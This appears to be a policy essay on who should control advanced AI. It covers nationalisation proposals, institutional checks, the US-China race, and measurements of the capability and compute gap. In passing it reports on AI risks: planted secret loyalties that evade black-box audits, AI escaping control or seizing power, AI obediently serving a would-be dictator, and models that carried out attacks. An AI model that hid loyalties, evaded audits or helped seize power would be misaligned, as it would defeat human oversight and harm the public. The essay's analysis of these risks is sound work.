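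Amodei partly agrees about the danger. He ranks AI companies fourth among the actors that might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic states with large data centres. The companies have the models, computers and expertise, and some could influence hundreds of millions of users. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, which means much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Amodei runs one of these companies, so he has an interest in ranking them last, although he did choose to include them.

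Schneier and Sanders (Nathan Sanders, not the senator) set out a more detailed plan for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They would turn the companies' research arms into something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the computers like water or electricity utilities, with strict rules on what they could charge. The models would be open to public inspection and designed to be useful instead of replacing people. Staff would earn civil service salaries.

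Under this plan, the government would take over only if the companies failed in the financial markets. That looked unlikely to happen soon in autumn 2026, when OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape. The plan also avoids the worst of Forethought's worries, because it separates research from computing and gives Congress a role alongside the president. State ownership of AI therefore need not mean that a single organisation controls it.

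A government could also develop AI alongside private companies. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre, summarises an earlier proposal by the same pair for an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run their own models under democratic control. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Public models would give people an alternative to the companies, which could still compete with the state. However, a public laboratory might struggle to afford frontier systems.

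Taking shares in the companies would do less to restrain them. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), Schneier and Sanders suggest that companies offer the government stock because they expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up. Socialists disagree about full public ownership. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond the half share that Senator Sanders proposes. The magazine also published *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which objects that employers use AI to make labour cheaper and concentrate power, whoever owns it.

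### What holds each in check

The table compares a private American company with national projects in the two leading powers.

| Check | Private American company | American national project | Chinese national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | People can sue, and judges can demand documents | People can sue only where Congress allows it, and officials can plead secrecy | Judges answer to the Communist Party |
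| Elections | Voters act through laws and regulators | Voters choose the president and Congress | Voters have no choice of ruling party |
| Competitors | Customers and staff can leave for a rival | Only foreign rivals remain | Only foreign rivals remain |
| Staff | Can resign and speak out, within their contracts | Can resign, but secrecy laws limit what they can reveal | Have little protection if they speak out |

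The strongest argument for a state project is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. This helps only if voters know what the project is doing and can still vote freely. Even then, AI can change a great deal in the four years between presidential elections.

Courts are generally a stronger check on companies than on governments. Alex Karp, who heads the data company Palantir, claimed in September 2026 that some AI companies may want to be nationalised because their customers will otherwise sue them, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*. He was guessing at other firms' motives, but the US government is harder to sue. People living downwind of its nuclear tests in Nevada blamed the fallout for their cancers, and ten of them or their families won in court in 1984. An appeals court overturned the ruling three years later because the law protects the government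 from lawsuits over its policy decisions. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until 1990.

Staff have most influence when they can work elsewhere. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the board left. Employees of a single national project could not make the same threat, because no other domestic developer would exist. But the episode also shows that a company's own safeguards can fail. OpenAI had given its board the power to put the company's mission before profit, and the board lost the first time it used that power against the chief executive.

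Competition does not guarantee restraint either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI in surveillance, policing and similar work, found that scattered systems can also advance authoritarianism, and that they escape oversight because they are scattered. Several companies could each supply one part of a surveillance state without anyone reviewing the whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe. On this view, safety depends on whether people can hold those in control to account and challenge their decisions.

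### What would change in China?

Several of the checks that a merger would weaken in the United States are already weak in China. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $35 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation the previous month. A government that can do this to one of its most successful companies can make AI companies obey without owning them. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome in China.

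A Chinese national project could still concentrate power further. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, but a state project might keep its best models secret. It would also leave fewer independent experts able to recognise a hidden loyalty.

It could also change the balance of power inside the Party. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong's death, Hua Guofeng and his allies arrested the "Gang of Four", a radical faction that included Mao's widow. They needed support from army leaders and from the unit that guarded the leadership. If AI systems loyal to one leader controlled the guards and the communications, his colleagues would have much less chance of removing him. Even senior officials who want the Party to stay in power therefore have reason to worry about who would command such a project.

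### Would safeguards last?

One approach is to split authority over the most dangerous systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons and banning their domestic use. He also proposes training AI systems to recognise and respond to legitimate oversight. Davidson and colleagues similarly want AI to refuse to help with a coup, even when the order comes from the head of the organisation that runs it. Such refusals would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. But people would still have to decide in advance whose orders count as lawful, and whoever controlled the training could try to remove the refusals.

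*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies that can compel evidence, and sunset clauses that end an AI system's authority to make decisions after a set time. The advantage of a sunset clause is that the project needs approval to continue, so critics don't have to win a vote to stop it.

Audits can find problems only if inspectors have enough access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model usually missed a planted loyalty, whereas checks of the training data were reliable. Inspectors of a national project would therefore need to see its training records, which it would probably classify. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will pay for enough of this research. They want the government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI security and private specialists try to corrupt models.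 A government can therefore help guard against secret loyalties without owning the developers.

Guaranteed outside access would limit how far the project could get ahead of everyone else. One way to provide it is to let private companies adapt and sell the project's models. Forethought also discusses requiring any leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method.) If effective compute grew tenfold a year, those models would be about a year behind. That gap might be tolerable at today's pace, but large if AI greatly sped up its own development. Amodei wants anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government to have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case.

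Forethought's main objection is that a project with enough power could ignore all these safeguards. Companies that face competition must sell good products to survive, but a monopoly would share its models only because a policy required it to, and governments can change policies.

Governments have also bypassed safeguards in secret. In 1978 Congress created a special court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court's approval. The public learned of this only in December 2005. The most effective resistance came from senior Justice Department officials, who prepared to resign over part of the programme in March 2004, and Bush changed it. A project that had replaced its lawyers and analysts with obedient AI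 would not have faced the threat of resignations.

The safeguards most likely to last are those that give other people real power before the project becomes dominant. A president can ignore an oversight board but cannot easily take back model weights that several companies already hold. However, shared weights are easier to steal, so some of the best protection against a domestic dictator would also help a foreign state obtain the technology.

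## Does it matter which state is ahead?

A government may accept the dangers of concentrating power at home because it expects a foreign victory to be worse. In the United States, the usual argument is that a democracy must build advanced AI before China does. This argument has four premises: advanced AI gives a state a large enough advantage to dominate all others, the first state to build it keeps that advantage, the winner controls its AI, and a democracy would use it very differently from a dictatorship.

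### The case for a democratic victory

The best-known version is in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* essays. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI rapidly improved itself.

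Aschenbrenner also fears that a defeat would be permanent, because nobody could overthrow a dictator who had a robot army. He bases this argument partly on democracies having better values. He also says he does not know which values are right, so he wants a world that can notice and correct its mistakes. That reason is stronger than an appeal to patriotism, but it would also count against a permanent American empire.

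He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months at the most dangerous stage or move much of its computing power to safety research, but a two-month lead would leave it no time to spare. He expects any treaty between close rivals to collapse, since a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He would have the United States negotiate with China only once an American victory was certain, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for safety rules.

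Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) compares two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese developers from copying its models. By 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair weak software, set international rules and negotiate from strength. In the second future, the controls still have loopholes and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them faster in its economy and army, its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and its cheap AI spreads through poorer countries.

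Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects a continuing contest without a definite end, over who has the best models, who makes most use of them at home, whose technology other countries adopt and who stays politically stable. It considers the models most important, citing its own Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. If a Chinese company had built it first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before the United States had anything similar. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policies it recommends.

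### Would advanced AI be decisive?

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence by using better sensors to locate submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors to shoot down the rest. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such an attack even if a superintelligence planned it (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at about the same time, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

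Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent decades building its arsenal and training people to use it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies that casts doubt on whether AI progress would quickly bring military dominance. An army still needs large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robot factories. But the advantage would then depend partly on industry, where China is strong. China received more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and dominates the refining of 19 of 20 important minerals (VandeHei, *Inside China's mind on AI*, 2026).

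*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead matters if it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could disable American weapons through cyberattacks and the Americans could neither detect the attacks nor repair the damage. A slightly higher benchmark score would not show that a country had such an advantage. Bauschard objects to competing for a vague goal, but still thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

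Mythos Preview is better evidence than the Gulf War that a lead in AI can quickly have military effects, because hacking needs no new factories. But breaking into a rival's networks would be far from enough to force a nuclear power to surrender.

### Would the leader stay ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering AI systems by capability. A state with a level 30 system might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A lead would then be worth little unless it was large, and large leads are hard to gain. Each advance may need much more computing power than the last, while a follower can copy or steal the leader's work. A follower that expected to lose for good could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

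The main reason to expect a growing gap is that AI increasingly helps develop its successors. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, so an advantage in chips grows into a lasting advantage in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but nobody knows how soon successive rounds of improvement would start to bring smaller gains.

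The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years. It did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin, partly because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when both had thousands of warheads. This history casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's assumption that a rival will accept a deal once it knows it has lost, although he gives nuclear weapons as a model for his plan. He could reply that superintelligence would be a far greater advantage than 50 bombs.

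A growing lead could also start a war. A 2025 FP Analytics report, cited by Bauschard, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three dangers of a race, alongside losing the race and losing control of AI. They think leaders might risk attacking a nuclear power if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, but they find such an attack hard to imagine while many politicians still regard the technology as science fiction. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression, whereas Aschenbrenner admits that states would have "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

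### Would the winner control its AI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum initially accept that AGI is coming soon and will give a decisive advantage, and argue that racing would still be a mistake. They list five catastrophes that it would make more likely:

- AI with the wrong aims seizes power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to take over the world.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
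- One disruption after another breaks society down.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems, each of which does what its own users want.

Technical research on making AI follow its makers' intentions would directly prevent only one of the five dangers, an AI takeover. Preventing the other four also requires laws, agreements and institutions, and parliaments do not speed up to keep pace with AI.

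Racing would also leave less time for technical safety research. If development ran twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn more from advanced models, which can also do some of the safety work. Both points are reasonable, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities. Such tests are far less useful to a developer that will not stop when a model fails them.

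Keeping a lead can also conflict with keeping control of the AI. Rapid self-improvement is the most likely way for one state to pull far ahead, and it is also when people would find it hardest to follow what their AI was doing. Bauschard says Amodei overlooks this conflict when he warns that AI may escape control but assumes that China's AI would obey the Party. This criticism is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided that.

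Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers take less care. By 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. In American government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse by customers. They are weaker evidence of which country would lose control of a much more capable system, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were American.

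Aschenbrenner's hope of using a lead for safety has some support in theory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more care when it is far ahead and everyone knows it. But the leading government would have to want to slow down. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue global dominance in AI, but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims.

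### How differently would the winners behave?

China's record gives strong reasons to fear its victory. Anthropic describes how security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities, and how China has exported such technology to other autocrats. The United States has stronger checks on its leaders, but Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence might still produce a dictator.

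A state's treatment of its own citizens is also an imperfect guide to how it would treat everyone else. Britain and France, for example, held free elections at home while ruling large empires. Conversely, Aschenbrenner concedes that China might leave other countries alone, although he would not bet on it.

The answer also depends on who is asking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish what serves a nation's interests from what is best for the world. Americans would lose much more from a Chinese victory than Brazilians or Indians might, since Brazil and India would face a dominant foreign power whichever country won. President Xi has tried to appeal to such countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help poorer nations develop it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',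 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Countries that are behind often favour sharing, so his remarks are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China wants to be a leading AI power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a 2018 order from Xi to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In the five-year plan it adopted in March 2026, China promises "extraordinary measures" to support this aim, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, five times as many as in the previous one. The analyst Kitsch Liao told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does.

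Evidence that the state is trying to build AGI first is much weaker. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. But a participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, noted that AGI takes up less than half a sentence of the 140-page plan. Another participant thought the Chinese phrase was ambiguous because it can also mean AI with many uses.

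Most of China's AI policy is about using AI. The government's "AI+" programme aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, VandeHei reports. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to focus heavily on robots and technological self-reliance. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given the success of Chinese developers. Guidelines issued in October also called for wider use of AI and self-reliance, along with systems to monitor AI and respond to emergencies, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*.

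Chinese companies spend far less than their American rivals. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese developers compete more on efficiency, wide adoption and AI for physical machines. They do so partly because they are short of advanced chips, so it does not prove a lack of ambition. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk openly about AGI, and that Zhipu, another developer, wants its next model to train itself completely. It suggests that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

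Beijing's fears differ from Washington's. VandeHei thinks China's leaders worry most about AI turning people against the Party. But in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that rapidly self-improving AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

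On this evidence, China wants to use AI throughout its economy and army, and is not visibly running a crash programme for AGI. Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, but its electricity use would be hard to hide. The evidence is also little help in predicting how Beijing would react to an American crash programme.

### How American companies promoted the race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others into how American companies have used fear of China. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put the United States behind Chinese competitors.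 Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for President Trump's 2025 AI plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules. Military suppliers also cited China while winning large contracts. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

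A financial motive does not make a claim false, and some of these people no doubt believe what they say. But people have also used the race story to support opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for keeping American chips out of China, whereas David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States would win by getting the world to use its technology. This suggests that people define "winning" to fit what they already want.

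Talk of a race may also help to start one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. This is one person's account, but it shows how American policy could weaken the Chinese officials and researchers most inclined to be careful.

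### Comparing a rival's victory with a catastrophe

To compare racing with restraint, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then cut each state's payoff when both race to 1 because such a race is so dangerous, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because it might not gain a decisive advantage.

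They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these numbers it is never the worse choice. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case depends on points that the payoffs leave out. Racing makes the rival more likely to race, so the real choice may be closer to 3 for holding back and 1 for racing. Cooperation may bring extra benefits. They also note that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case a state might do better to hold back even if its rival races.

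Another example with invented numbers makes this last comparison explicit. Suppose a home victory is worth 1, a rival's victory v and a catastrophe 0. Let w be the home state's chance of winning and c the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. The expected value is

c × [w + (1 − w)v]

In this example, a state that holds back has a 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe (c) and, if it does, a 0.6 chance of finishing ahead of its rival (w). Racing raises w to 0.8 but lowers c. If the rival finishing ahead is worth 0.2 times as much as the state finishing ahead (v), holding back has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.68, or 0.612, and racing has one of 0.84c. Racing is then the better choice if c stays above about 0.73, so it can add up to about 17 percentage points of catastrophic risk. If v is 0.8, the expected values are 0.828 for holding back and 0.96c for racing, so racing is better only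 if it adds less than about 4 points.

The table gives the most extra risk, in percentage points, that would still make racing worthwhile.

| Assumptions | v = 0.2 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| The rival speeds up too, so w rises only to 0.7 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| There is only a 50% chance that winning is decisive | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Both changes together | 4 | 2 | 1 |

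The third case assumes that coming second does no harm if winning is not decisive, so doubting that winning would be decisive has the same effect as raising v.

Some people would put v below 0. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". If v were −0.5, racing would be worthwhile until it added about 39 percentage points of risk. Aschenbrenner would also question whether racing lowers c, since he expects the United States to use its lead for safety. If he is right, racing is worthwhile whenever v is below 1. Much of the dispute is therefore about v and how much risk racing adds.

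The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose each state that races adds 10 percentage points of risk and improves its own chance of winning by 20 points, and each values the other's victory at 0.2. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, their chances of winning are the same as before and c falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so the home state's expected value drops from 0.612 to 0.476. If each valued the other's victory at 0.8, each would do better by holding back, whatever the other did. Two rivals could therefore avoid a race without trusting each other to hold back, if each considered the other's victory acceptable.

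## How far ahead are the leading powers?

On most public tests, the best Chinese AI models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. President Trump's figure of a year or more is higher, though it could be right if it includes systems that American companies have not released. Both countries are ahead of everyone else, but few researchers have tried to measure by how much.

### The gap between the United States and China

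Researchers usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, which stay on their developers' computers. This is a rough way to compare China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

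Such a gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

Other estimates use different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, looked at the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured in the hours a person would need. Tom's Hardware describes Mozilla's results in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

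Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. CAISI, an American testing centre, found that it matched the general ability of an OpenAI model about six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Estimate | What the tests measure | Gap in months |
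|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability | About 6 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can prepare for public tests, and the questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind when the questions were public and eight to ten when they were private. Public tests therefore probably make followers look closer than they are. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical work, and guessed that it was six months behind. Raschka's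 method put it 95 days behind.

The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Epoch AI's figures show a larger gap in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, so it is unclear whether China is especially far behind in hacking. CAISI still considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

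The size of the measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. SemiAnalysis scored models relative to the best results of their period, which it set at 100. On this scale DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. The two models were close on the tests of the day, but such scores can't show how they would compare on harder work. Users' preferences can also make the gap look small. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. By the usual formula for such rankings, users would prefer the American model only about 56% of the time.

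Harder tests can make the same countries look much further apart. In Mozilla's data, which end on 1 September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm then changed the tests. By late autumn, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points, 65 to 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Both the new tests and the new models contributed to the larger gap.

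Comparing open models with closed ones leaves out China's closed models. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves, so China's best models may be closer to the frontier than its open-weight models are.

American companies also have stronger models than those they have released. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data show a further improvement from GPT-6.2, its newest public model, to its next internal one. If an American company held back each model for three months and its Chinese rival released each of its models immediately, a three-month gap between their public models would mean a real gap of six months. But Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the public gap. Trump may have had unreleased models in mind, but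 he did not explain his figure.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Mozilla calculated that the length of task models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, and the report's data end before the United States tightened its chip controls.

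### Computing power, electricity and talent

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The American share rose from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the chips, but they were less powerful on average. These figures count chips where they are installed, so China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

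China's own chips are far from filling the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures don't measure the gap between the two countries, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips and American ones also use chips from Google and Amazon. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 thousand trillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 thousand trillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and has half the memory. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips and can't yet make the fastest type of memory on a large scale.

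Chinese models are closer to American ones than China's chips would suggest, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Heffernan reports an IFP estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which would give it a lead of about 13 months if nobody distilled its models. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months. Trump's figure is therefore close to what the lead might be without distillation.

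Electricity is China's clearest advantage, but it can't replace chips. China generates about twice as much as the United States, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power also has a limited effect on the cost of AI computing. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), modelled that cost in 85 countries and found that it differed by only 12% to 20%, because most of it goes on hardware, which has a similar price everywhere. If China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers, its ability to build power stations quickly would matter much more.

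China trains many of the world's best AI researchers, but a large share of them work in the United States. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and give researchers fewer chips for trying out ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Qian is arguing against the idea that China is about to win, and the study's sample is small. But DeepSeek has produced strong models with few people, so staff numbers are a weak guide to the gap between the two countries.

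The gap in spending is also wide. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion.

### How export controls work, and the November 2026 rule

A ban on selling chips takes years to have its full effect, because the target country can keep using the chips it already has. The effect grows as rivals install newer chips in larger numbers. Chinese developers could also legally rent the banned chips in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had signed five- to seven-year contracts with Chinese customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank.

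A US Commerce Department rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The rule also closes a loophole that let chip factories certify for themselves that they could make advanced chips for Chinese designers. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Officials will decide case by case.

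ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The rented chips suitable for such training equal about 1.2 million H100s, roughly the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of this rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five to six months. The delay in model capability would probably be shorter than this delay in computing power, because Chinese developers can still copy others' work.

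The rule's effect depends on enforcement. It exempts computers that only recommend content, such as the next video in an app. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, probably rents a large share of the capacity in Malaysia, so much of the computing power could stay in place if officials interpret the exemption generously. Chips also reach Chinese companies through intermediaries that look harmless. When ChinaTalk published its analysis, the rule did not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expected officials to correct this.

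Losing access to overseas computing power would hurt Moonshot more than most Chinese developers because it prefers to rent abroad. If it loses all of that computing power, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

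Less frequent releases would increase the average gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose each one came out three months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3 did. With six months between releases, the gap would average six months and peak at nine. With twelve months between releases, it would average nine months and peak at fifteen. Smaller updates and releases from other Chinese developers would make China's gap shorter than this.

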